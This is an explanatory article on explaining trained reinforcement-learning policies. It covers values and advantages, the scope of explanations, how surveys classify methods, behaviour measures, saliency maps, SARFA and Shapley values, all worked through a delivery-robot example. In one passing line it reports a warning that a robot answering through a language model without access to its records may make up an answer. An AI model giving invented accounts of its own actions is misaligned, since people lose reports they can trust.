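# Explaining trained reinforcement-learning policies, from single actions to whole-policy summaries

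## Learned policies and what it means to explain them afterwards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error how to act in an *environment*, such as a board game, a simulated factory or a real street. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks one of the available *actions*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent is not told which action was right. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time and produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

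Many policies are now neural networks. The people who trained such a policy can watch everything it does and still not know why, which makes it hard to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tried. Explainable reinforcement learning is a young field that tries to explain this behavior. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreement on how to classify them. Much of the work produces *post hoc* explanations, which are made after training has ended and leave the policy unchanged.

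### States, rewards and values

In an invented example, a delivery robot comes to a fork between LONG, a safe detour, and SHORT, a quicker route that runs past a pit. The robot's state at the fork holds two readings, whether there is ice on the ground and how much charge the battery has left. The trained policy takes LONG on icy days and SHORT on dry ones. The example is small enough that anyone can check an explanation of the policy by hand.

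Researchers usually describe an environment as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption often fails for real robots because they can't observe everything relevant. Ours, for example, can't see whether there is ice around the bend, so it has to act on a partial observation.

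The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates its effect with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step down has any value, so an agent further up has no basis for choosing a direction. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in the middle square gets 1 whether it goes down or up, because it can go up, come back and still collect the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going down from the middle is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.729, so the agent heads straight for the exit. The choice of $\gamma$ may also be the whole explanation for a policy that looks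 reckless, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ a fall into a pit twenty steps after the fork counts only about an eighth as much as an immediate one.

Three quantities measure how good things are under a given policy $\pi$. The *state value* is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows the policy from there on. The *Q-value* is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

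$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid \text{state } s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid \text{state } s, \text{ first action } a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The state value is also the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action: $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value acts *greedily*.

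Suppose the Q-values at the icy fork are 6 for LONG and 4 for SHORT. The policy always takes LONG there, so the state value is 6, the advantage of LONG is 0 and the advantage of SHORT is −2. If the policy took LONG only nine times in ten, with the Q-values unchanged, the state value would drop to 5.8 and the advantages would become +0.2 and −1.8. Advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities always sum to zero. LONG therefore has an advantage of 0 simply because the robot always takes it, and the choice may still be important.

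LONG's value of 6 holds only if the robot keeps following this policy after the fork. Under a policy that drove badly on the detour, LONG's value would be lower. In a trained system, Q-values are also estimates and can be wrong. Some algorithms learn Q-values and use them to choose actions, but others learn a policy and a state value, so there may be no Q-values to look up.

### Why nobody can simply read the network

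The robot's policy could be written on a card, but when the state is a camera image or a long list of continuous readings, no table can hold an entry for every state, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network replaces the table with a long calculation. It takes the state as numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer using weights set in training, and outputs preferences over the actions. No single part of the network corresponds to the icy fork. The same weights are used for every state, which lets the network handle states it has never met but also makes any one weight uninformative on its own. All the numbers in the network can be inspected, but we lack a way to translate them into terms people understand.

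*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attempts to translate a network that plays Sokoban into terms people can understand. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The network has 96 internal channels, each a grid laid over the board. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 hold planned paths. A high value on a square of a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. To check this, they wiped what those 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37. By editing the channels that feed directly into the next move, they could make the agent take a different move of their choosing 99.7% of the time.

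This is about the best anyone has done at reading a policy from its weights, and the researchers themselves describe the result as partial. They could find no pattern in 21 of the channels. The game has four moves and a ten-by-ten board, and its grid helped them a great deal because the channels line up with squares that a person can see. A small team of specialists can therefore partly read a small neural policy, given a lot of time, but most people who need an explanation cannot do that.

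### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A designer can avoid the problem by making the policy readable from the start. The robot could run on the rule *if there is ice, take LONG; otherwise take SHORT*. Reading that rule would then fully explain which action follows from which state. Milani and colleagues call this intrinsic interpretability. The approach is popular. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, as rules, decision trees, equations or programs, compared with 34 that fit a readable model to an opaque policy.

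This approach has drawbacks. Decision trees normally split on one feature at a time, and they can't be trained by following gradients, as networks usually are, because a yes-or-no branch has no useful slope. One workaround that Milani and colleagues describe is to train a "soft" tree with smooth branches and then convert them to yes-or-no branches, which loses some performance. A tree can also be too large to understand, for example if it has ten thousand branches.

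Post hoc explanation leaves the opaque policy unchanged and adds a separate explanation of it. That explanation may well be the same sentence about ice, but it now comes from a *surrogate*, a simpler model trained to imitate the network, and it describes the network only as far as the imitation holds. Suppose the network took SHORT on ice whenever the battery fell below 5%. The sentence would be wrong in exactly those cases, and a reader couldn't tell from its wording. *Fidelity* is how well an explanation agrees with the policy it describes, and measuring it is a separate problem.

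Some methods fall between the two. The method in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) leaves the learned policy unchanged but keeps an extra record during training, so it can't be applied to a policy that has already been trained. The record is needed because an explainer can't recover some information later.

### What the explainer has to work with

At a minimum, an explainer needs access to the policy's inputs and outputs. That is enough to flip the ice reading, leave the battery reading alone and see whether the action changes. Methods that need only this access treat the agent as a black box and are called *model-agnostic*. They work on any policy, including one bought from a supplier who won't reveal its internals, but they only show how the policy behaves in the states someone thought to try.

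Q-values add strength of preference. A robot that scores LONG at 6 and SHORT at 4 prefers LONG more strongly than one that scores them at 6 and 5.99, though both take LONG. But a Q-value is a single expected return, so it doesn't show which outcomes produced it. The 4 for SHORT could be an even gamble between a quick delivery worth 10 and a fall worth −2, or a certain 4 because the wheels slip on ice and the parcel arrives late.

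Yau and colleagues proved this point. In their example, the agent starts at a junction with two exits, and each exit leads to a second choice between outcomes worth 2 and 1. Both exits are therefore worth 2, so two routes are equally good. Nobody can tell from the starting value of 2 alone which route the agent expects to take. The proof applies only when the environment has more than one best policy and the explainer has nothing but values to go on. But values can be ambiguous even without a tie, as the robot's 4 shows.

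A *simulator* gets around part of this problem. The explainer can put the robot back at the icy fork, force it down SHORT a thousand times and count the falls. But this measures what would happen, which can differ from the outcomes reflected in the agent's values. Yau and colleagues show this difference in blackjack, with an agent trained on a small, fixed set of recorded play. The agent overestimated its chance of going bust on another card, so it stopped drawing too early. Simulating the game gives the true odds, which don't explain why the agent stopped early.

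Access to the weights allows the kind of study carried out on Sokoban, though the methods usually suit only one type of network. Only the training data, if anyone kept it, can show whether the robot ever drove SHORT on ice while it was learning or whether the 4 was guessed from experience on dry days.

### A choice in a sequence

Many explanation methods come from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. A classifier's label for one X-ray doesn't affect the next X-ray it receives, so it makes sense to explain the label by pointing to the part of the image that produced it. An agent's action, however, changes what the agent will face next, and training favoured the action because of what tends to follow from it. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that borrowed methods fall short for this reason. *Feature attribution*,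 which scores each part of the state by its contribution to the action, may correctly identify what triggered the action, but it doesn't show how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective or how the agent would deal with the possible consequences.

For example, attribution at the icy fork would correctly give the robot's "ice" reading a high score and its "battery" reading a low one. But the pit may be the whole reason for the detour, and even accurate scores for the two readings can't include it because it isn't in the state. A second robot that avoided SHORT because ice drains the battery could produce the same scores.

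People seem to want explanations to include an action's purpose. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intentions, and *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) likewise argues that people tend not to look for a list of the conditions behind a single action. But Baier and colleagues note that users readily see a mind in systems that act over time, and a fluent story about what the robot "was trying to do" may have no basis in the policy. It is safer to define an action's purpose as the later consequences that led training to prefer it over other actions, because that is a claim about rewards and outcomes, which someone can check. The researchers found something closer to the everyday meaning of purpose in the Sokoban network, whose activations contain the planned moves before the agent makes them,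 but another policy may not contain a plan at all.

### Who is asking

Explanation research has concentrated on why-questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, tested whether these are the questions people want answered. They showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want to ask. Only 9.8% were why-questions. The largest group, 21.4%, asked for details of what the robot had done. Participants also rated how important each question was. Questions about hypothetical problems and about how the robot makes sure it gets things right ranked highest, and why-questions ranked second from last. Novices asked more about simple facts, while people with more experience of robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions.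 The participants watched clips rather than living with a robot, and only four had ever programmed one, so the figures are weak evidence of what engineers need.

The person waiting for the parcel, for example, might ask which way the robot went and how late it will be. Both answers can be read from a log, without any theory of explanation. "What will it do if the ice starts halfway along SHORT?" is harder to answer, because someone has to query the policy in a state that hasn't occurred. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a robot that speaks through a language model, without access to the relevant records, may make up an answer.

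The robot's developer worries instead that the policy may have learned to respond to the battery reading and not to the ice. Cold weather weakens batteries, so charge is also low on icy mornings. Such a policy would behave correctly on nearly every observed day, but would drive the robot past the pit on ice after a fresh charge. The developer needs to know which reading the choice depends on and, if it is the wrong one, which training experience led to that.

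An auditor who has to approve the robot for public streets needs to know whether it takes SHORT for any combination of readings with ice on the ground, how often that combination would come up in a winter, and whether any of the answer would still hold if the company retrained the robot in spring. An account of one Tuesday morning is of little use for these questions.

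## The scope of an explanation and how surveys classify the methods

The *scope* of an explanation is how much behaviour it covers. A person waiting for a parcel from a delivery robot asks about one trip, while an auditor asks about every icy day the robot might meet. The same explanation can be true at one scope and false at another. For example, "It took the detour because of the ice" may be right about last Tuesday but wrong as a general account of the robot. A good way to identify an explanation's scope is to ask what would show it to be false.

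### Four scopes and what would refute each

The narrowest scope is one action in one state, as in the claim that the robot chose LONG this morning because of the ice reading. To test this claim, someone can change only that reading and query the policy again. If the robot still chooses LONG, that is evidence against the claim but doesn't disprove it. The robot might choose LONG whenever there is ice or the battery is low. If both were true this morning, the low battery would be sufficient for the robot to choose LONG even with the ice reading changed.

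An explanation of one trajectory covers a single recorded run and usually identifies which steps decided its outcome. Suppose someone says the parcel was late because the robot took LONG at the fork. A tester can reset a simulator to the fork, force the robot down SHORT and let the policy continue. If the parcel arrives just as late because of a queue at the next bridge, the claim is false. Chance can also make two runs differ, so the tester needs to average many reruns. The claim depends on the road as well as the policy, so roadworks could make it false for the next trip even if the network stays the same.

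A recurring behaviour is a pattern across many episodes, such as the robot driving past the pit on ice after a fresh charge. A single icy trip on which it took the detour doesn't refute a claim about what it tends to do. The tester has to decide which states count and then measure how often the pattern appears in them. The explanation that the robot responds to its charge and not to the ice fails if changing the charge leaves that rate the same.

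The widest scope is the whole policy. The rule *if there is ice, take LONG; otherwise take SHORT* covers every state, so a single exception refutes it if it is meant strictly. People usually mean such a rule as an approximation, in which case they should state how often it agrees with the policy and over which states. If a nearly empty battery makes the robot take SHORT on one icy trip in fifty, the rule is right on 98% of icy trips, but it misses all the low-battery ones, which are the trips that should worry an auditor.

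Some explanations of a whole policy, such as a set of video clips, are not statements that can be true or false. Even when every clip is a genuine recording, a viewer can draw a false conclusion about situations the clips don't show, so a test has to examine the viewer's conclusions.

### What the surveys sort by

The oldest scheme includes only the narrowest and widest of these scopes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) adopted it from research on classifiers. It calls an explanation *local* if it covers a specific decision and *global* if it covers the model's entire behaviour. It also separates intrinsic explanations from post hoc ones. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives a standard example of each scope. A *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed to an action, is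 local, and a decision tree that imitates the whole network is global. *TREX* (2026) still describes this scheme as commonly used.

Puiutta and Veith note that global explanations lead people to trust a model, while local ones lead them to trust a single prediction. A good explanation of Tuesday's detour is local, so it doesn't justify a customer's conclusion that the robot is safe on ice.

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) later objected, in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, that the scheme has no place for components specific to reinforcement learning, such as the reward. They sort methods by the component each one explains: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. For the robot, a readable rule for choosing routes would explain the agent's model. Splitting LONG's value of 6 into a delivery bonus and a risk of falling would explain the reward, and a score for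 the ice reading would explain the state. An account of how the robot divides the trip into stages would explain the task.

Milani and colleagues divide explanation methods into three classes. *Feature importance* covers the immediate context of single actions. *Learning process and MDP* covers influential training experience and parts of the Markov decision process, such as the reward. *Policy level* covers long-term behaviour. They also describe the limits of each class. Feature importance gives no information about plans or subtasks. Explanations in the second class generally need extra information or learning during training, which rules them out for a policy that is already trained. Policy-level explanations are summaries, so they have to leave out detail.

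*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts methods into four levels. Feature-level methods find the important parts of an observation, state-level methods find the critical steps in a trajectory, and dataset-level methods find the most influential training data. The model level covers policies that people can read. Cheng and colleagues use "local" differently from Puiutta and Veith, applying it to a method that scores the steps of one given trajectory, which may contain hundreds of decisions. The term "local explanation" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

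Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, classify explanations by the kind of cause they give instead of by how much behaviour they cover. They start from the psychologists Böhm and Pfister's model of how people explain behaviour. Someone with a grazed hand might say only "I tripped", or might add that they are clumsy, feared getting hurt and put out a hand to break the fall. The version for artificial agents has seven parts: perception, expectations, disposition, goal, events, action and outcome. "Disposition" here means a temporary internal motive, such as a safety threshold the agent has just passed, and "expectations" are the social rules the agent is supposed to respect.

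According to Dazeley and colleagues, most existing research needs only perception, action and outcome, because the usual agent has one fixed goal. Citing that goal adds little, since "to deliver the parcel" explains LONG and SHORT equally well. Within perception they distinguish five questions: what the agent perceived, how that led to the action, why it didn't lead to another action, what change would have led to that other action, and how the perception affected the outcome. If the robot's ice sensor has failed, only the first question matters.

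Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and ten earlier reviews, some of them very small (Puiutta and Veith covered 15 studies). Bekkemoen distinguishes interpretable agents, agents with built-in explanations and post hoc methods, and also classifies methods by whether the system generates the explanation, a readable representation contains it, or a person has to find it by inspection. Bekkemoen also has the best objection to the word "global", which is that it covers both imitations and summaries of a policy, although only an imitation can answer a specific why-question. A person can look up a particular situation in a decision tree, but a reel of clips has an answer only if it includes the right clip.

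Saulières classifies each method by what it explains and how it explains it. The target can be the policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods is part of the "how". This scheme is the easiest to use for someone who starts with a question, and it is the only one of these that treats a single run as a separate target. It has no separate target for a recurring behaviour.

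### How the research divides by scope

Saulières counts 176 works at the policy level, 90 at the action level and only 13 at the sequence level. Saulières suggests that this reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where nearly all methods explain either one decision or the whole model. Classifiers have no trajectories, so that research had no sequence-level methods to borrow. Saulières presents this as an assumption and doesn't test it, but it is plausible. The survey appeared in October 2026 but only includes papers up to 2024, so the counts leave out nearly two years of work.

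The figure of 176 includes the 54 works on readable policies and 33 that make part of the environment's description readable by design, for example by writing the reward function as a tree. Neither group explains an opaque policy after training. Without them, 89 works remain: 34 surrogates, 29 summaries, 16 that simplify the state space and 10 visual tools. That is almost exactly the number at the action level, but the comparison is rough because the action-level count also includes methods that have to be built into the agent, such as 15 that use attention mechanisms (network components that weight parts of an image). At least 30 of the 176 works also did not have explanation as their main aim. The counts are therefore poor evidence that researchers prefer to explain whole policies. However, the shortage of work on trajectories is too large to be explained by these choices about what to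 count.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys and found 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions, 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories and 3 on the agent's objectives. This second count adds little confirmation of the first. Two of the surveys have no class for trajectories, so anyone using them would have put work on trajectories in another class. The third is a 2025 version of Saulières's own survey.

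### Methods that fit more than one class

Methods that extract decision trees from trained networks have been put in very different categories, depending on the classification scheme. A well-known example is VIPER, which trains trees to imitate a network. The resulting tree models the whole policy, but a person can also follow one branch to find out why the agent took a particular action.

| Survey | Sorts by | Where an extracted tree or program goes |
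|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | scope and timing | global, post hoc |
| Milani and colleagues | aim of the explanation | feature importance |
| Qing and colleagues | component explained | agent model, "self-explainable" |
| Dazeley and colleagues | kind of cause | perception |
| Cheng and colleagues | level | model level |
| Saulières | target and manner | policy, as a surrogate |

Milani and colleagues focus on how a user can use the tree to find the features behind each action. Saulières focuses on what the method produces, and argues that the readable policy is the main result and that the explanation of any one action follows from it. Both views are reasonable. The label "self-explainable" is more misleading. Qing and colleagues define it as covering models designed to be readable throughout training, but VIPER starts with an opaque network that is already trained, so its tree is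 a surrogate. Cheng and colleagues also blur the distinction between models that are readable by design and surrogates, because their examples of model-level trees include one that Saulières lists as readable by design and one listed as a surrogate.

Qing and colleagues criticise the scheme of Milani and colleagues for this kind of overlap. Their examples are readable programs, which are classed under feature importance but also show long-term goals, and summaries of behaviour, which are classed at the policy level but also pick out training experience. They instead file each method under its primary objective, which gives every method one place but still requires someone to decide which objective is primary.

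*Shapley values* are used at more than one level. They come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. When the players are the features of a state and the result is the chosen action, they explain one action. Saulières lists 13 works of this kind at the action level and 6 at the policy level, with four works appearing in both lists. The policy-level works typically compute the values for every state in one or more episodes and plot them together, so the calculation can be the same as for a single action, repeated over more states. Such a plot supports a claim about the whole policy only if those episodes are typical. Cheng and colleagues describe a third use, at the dataset level, where the players are pieces of training data and the values show which pieces the policy learned most from.

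The scope of a clip depends on how it is used. Suppose a recording shows the robot stopping at the icy fork and turning onto LONG. Someone investigating a late parcel would treat it as evidence about one trip. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out moments where the choice of action matters a great deal, might select the same clip to show how the robot behaves in general. This second use also assumes that the robot acts similarly at moments outside the selection. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines two scopes, using a set of clips to convey the general strategy and a breakdown of expected rewards to explain individual actions.

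EDGE, which learns to predict an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that contributed most to it, may be the hardest method to classify. Saulières classifies it under sequences. Milani and colleagues put it under learning process and MDP, among methods that break down the reward. Cheng and colleagues place it at the state level and call it a global explanation of the policy network. Each label fits some aspect of EDGE, but each would lead a reader to expect a different kind of explanation. Scope is best treated as a property of the claim someone makes with a method's output, since the output alone often doesn't determine it.

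### A recurring behaviour as the target

Rachum and colleagues argue that existing targets of explanation miss a common kind of question. In their example, a music service with millions of songs plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests, and its operators want to know why. Any single play may be a good choice, so there is nothing to explain about that action. An explanation of the whole policy would mostly concern requests that the service handles well. Rachum and colleagues therefore propose a new problem, *Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, in which the user names a behaviour and asks for an explanation of it.

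Their idea of behaviour comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that to be a smoker is to be likely to smoke in certain conditions. They draw four properties from this. A behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose. It recurs across episodes, it comes in degrees, and it concerns only some states or some aspects of the action. They then define a *behaviour measure* as any function that takes a policy and returns a single number:

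$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, and a larger value of $m(\pi)$ means that policy $\pi$ shows the behaviour more strongly. In their examples, $m$ is an average over a fixed collection of observations $\mathcal{D}$. For the delivery robot, a measure of risky driving on ice could be

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\pi(\text{SHORT} \mid o)\big]$$

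where $\mathcal{D}$ contains observations from the icy fork. Suppose it contains four, with the battery at 90%, 60%, 30% and 3%, and that a slightly random version of the robot takes SHORT with probability 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.92. The measure is then 0.25. If nobody had thought to include the nearly empty battery, it would be about 0.03, and the robot would look safe.

The measure turns "Why does the robot keep doing this?" into "Why is $m(\pi)$ high?" It can also express a contrast, such as the probability of SHORT on ice with a full battery minus its probability on ice with a low one. This difference measures how much more likely the robot is to risk SHORT on ice after a fresh charge, which the developer in the earlier example wanted to know. Because the observations stay fixed, a programmer can compute $m$ without running the robot. When the formula is smooth, the programmer can also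 calculate how each weight in the network affects $m$.

Existing tools come close to answering this question. ASQ-IT lets a user describe a situation, such as a car that starts behind another in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, and plays back matching recordings. It shows what the agent does in such cases but doesn't measure the pattern or explain it. Rachum and colleagues describe how three other methods could take a behaviour measure $m$ as their target. One would find the training records that raised $m$, another would divide $m$ among the features of the observation, and a third would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings $m$ to a chosen level.

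They show that a behaviour can be defined and measured, but they did not build any of these explanations. They rewrote a driving simulator so that programs can calculate gradients through it, and trained an agent on a four-lane highway with fifty other cars. They then hand-picked six situations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up led to a crash within two time steps, and plotted the average probability that the agent takes the fatal action over the course of training. The agent first learned to survive by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. After about four million time steps it began to speed up, and collisions increased. The researchers attribute the increase to the reward, in which the gain from extra speed outweighed the penalty for the additional crashes. They base this on a breakdown of the reward, so it does not test the new kind of explanation.

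The definition allows any number computed from a policy, including, as the researchers point out, the expected return that training maximises. It also allows a measure built on one observation, which describes only a single choice, so whether $m$ captures a recurring behaviour depends on the person who writes it. Because the observations are fixed, $m$ also doesn't reflect how often the agent encounters them. A driver who learned to avoid all six dangerous positions would crash less, but could keep the same score.

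Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the observations can be very difficult, and they give overtaking as an example. One policy may pull out 20 metres behind the car in front and another at 10 metres, so a measure built around the first distance could miss the second policy's overtaking. A policy may also act senselessly in states it never visits, which would distort any measure that includes them. And to overtake, the car has to change lanes, speed up and move back at different times. A usable measure would have to combine all of these actions, and the six highway situations don't test whether anyone can write one.

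## Explaining one action by the features of the state

Feature attribution explains one action by scoring the parts of the state. When the state is an image, the scores form a saliency map, a heat map over the image. Researchers calculate the scores in several ways, and two methods can give the same pixel very different scores.

### Spoiling part of the image

One way to find out whether an agent uses part of an image is to spoil that part and see whether the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with agents that play Atari video games. Their networks output both a policy and an estimate of the state value. The method blurs a small patch of the current frame, feeds the altered frame to the network and measures how far each output moves:

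$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$. The vector $\pi_u$ holds the raw scores that the network turns into action probabilities. The frames are 80 pixels square, and the method blurs around every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes about 256 altered frames. Because the formula squares the differences, the map shows that a patch mattered but not whether it made the action more or less likely.

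Earlier work on classifiers covered image patches with a grey square, but the square adds its own edge and colour, and the network may react to those. A blur makes the position of a ball uncertain without adding a new object.

Greydanus and colleagues checked the method by planting a known cause. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint" pixels to the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random hints. Both kinds of agent played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps distinguished them in all three games, because only the agents given real hints relied on them. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The share of students who picked the control agent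 as having the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them.

The maps also helped with debugging. Several weak Ms. Pac-Man agents had maps that didn't highlight the ghosts, which led the researchers to look at the reward. They found that being caught by a ghost brought a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

### Gradients, attention and objects

A *gradient* method needs no altered frames. It uses one backward pass through the network to calculate how quickly an output would change with a very small change in each pixel. This is fast, but a tiny change in brightness may not correspond to anything that can happen in the game, and Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to interpret. Later variants produce smoother maps. *Integrated gradients*, for example, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. All of these methods need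 access to the network's weights, so they cannot be used on a policy that someone can only query.

If a network has an attention mechanism, plotting the weight it gives each region of the image produces a saliency map with almost no extra work. However, the designer has to build the mechanism in before training. The weights also measure how much information from each region passed through the mechanism, not what the agent would have done without that information.

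Rahul Iyer and colleagues proposed masking whole objects in 2018. Their method finds known objects in the frame by matching them against stored pictures, then paints one over with the background colour. It measures the resulting drop in the Q-value of the chosen action $\hat a$ as $Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$, where $s$ is the original state and $s'$ is the altered one. A score for "the ghost" is easier to understand than a score for a patch of pixels, but someone has to supply the list of objects.

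### Isolating the chosen action

These scores can highlight things that have nothing to do with the action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but the earlier methods highlight it because removing it changes the value of every move by about the same amount. The blur method's formula highlights a black pawn that is equally irrelevant to the move played, because removing the pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive and so changes the policy's output.

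Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), treats these as two separate errors. It first converts the Q-values into relative preferences and measures how much the preference for the chosen action falls:

$$\Delta p = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}} - \frac{e^{Q(s',\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)}}$$

The first fraction is the preference in the real state and the second is the preference in the altered one, with $b$ running over all the actions.

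A feature that lowers all Q-values equally now has no effect. The method then leaves out the chosen action, computes the relative preferences among the others and measures how much these changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It turns this into a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1 and combines the two parts:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

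This combination, a harmonic mean, is low if either part is low.

At the delivery robot's icy fork, LONG is worth 6 and SHORT is worth 4, so the relative preference for LONG is 0.88. If hiding a reading lowers both values by 3, Iyer's formula gives that reading a score of 3, while $\Delta p$ is 0. If hiding the ice reading changes LONG's value to 5 and SHORT's to 6, the preference for LONG drops to 0.27, $\Delta p$ is 0.61 and the SARFA score is 0.76. With only one alternative action, $K$ is always 1, so the second part of the method would matter only if the robot had a third option, such as waiting. SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would change the scores without changing a greedy robot's behaviour.

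Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, either with no map or with one of three kinds.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blur method's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer's formula | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than none, but in these figures players did worse with either older method than with no map. The study measures whether a map helps a person find a good move, not whether it shows what the program's choice depended on.

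Puri and colleagues acknowledge limits to SARFA. It removes things, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. Some altered states are impossible, such as Pong without a paddle. SARFA also alters only one feature at a time. If the robot had two ice sensors and took LONG whenever either detected ice, hiding one would change nothing, and both would score zero.

### LIME and Shapley values

Two methods from research on classifiers avoid this last problem by altering several features together. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides an image into patches of similar pixels, blanks out many random combinations of patches and records the policy's output each time. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to these results, counting the versions closest to the original more heavily. Each patch's score is its weight in this model. The scores depend on how the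 image was divided and on how well a weighted sum fits the policy near that state.

Shapley values take every combination of features into account. For $n$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the probability of the action when only the features in $C$ are known. The formula amounts to revealing the features one by one, noting how much the probability moves when feature $i$ appears, and averaging over all possible orders.

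Suppose a version of the robot acts partly at random and has reached the fork on six days:

| Number of days | Ice | Battery | Probability of LONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | low | 0.9 |
| 1 | yes | high | 0.7 |
| 3 | no | low | 0.1 |
| 1 | no | high | 0.5 |

We want to explain the first row. With nothing known, the probability of LONG is the average over all six days, 0.4. With only the ice known, it is the average over the two icy days, 0.8. With only the low battery known, it is the average over the four low-battery days, 0.3. With both known, it is 0.9.

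If ice comes first, it raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and the battery then adds 0.1. If the battery comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.3, and ice then adds 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives ice a score of (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 and the battery a score of (0.1 − 0.1)/2 = 0. The scores add up to 0.5, the difference between today's probability (0.9) and the average (0.4).

The battery scores zero even though it affects the policy. A low battery makes LONG more likely on ice (0.9 instead of 0.7) and much less likely on dry ground (0.1 instead of 0.5). The score is zero because the battery's effects, averaged over the two orders, cancel out in this state. A feature that never changes the probability must score zero, but the reverse doesn't hold. An auditor who skipped tests with different battery levels because of the zero would miss a fivefold change in how often the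 robot takes LONG on dry ground.

### What the policy does with unknown features

A policy normally needs every reading, so someone has to decide what $v(C)$ means when some are missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average over the states that the agent actually visits and that match the known features, as the robot example did:

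$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

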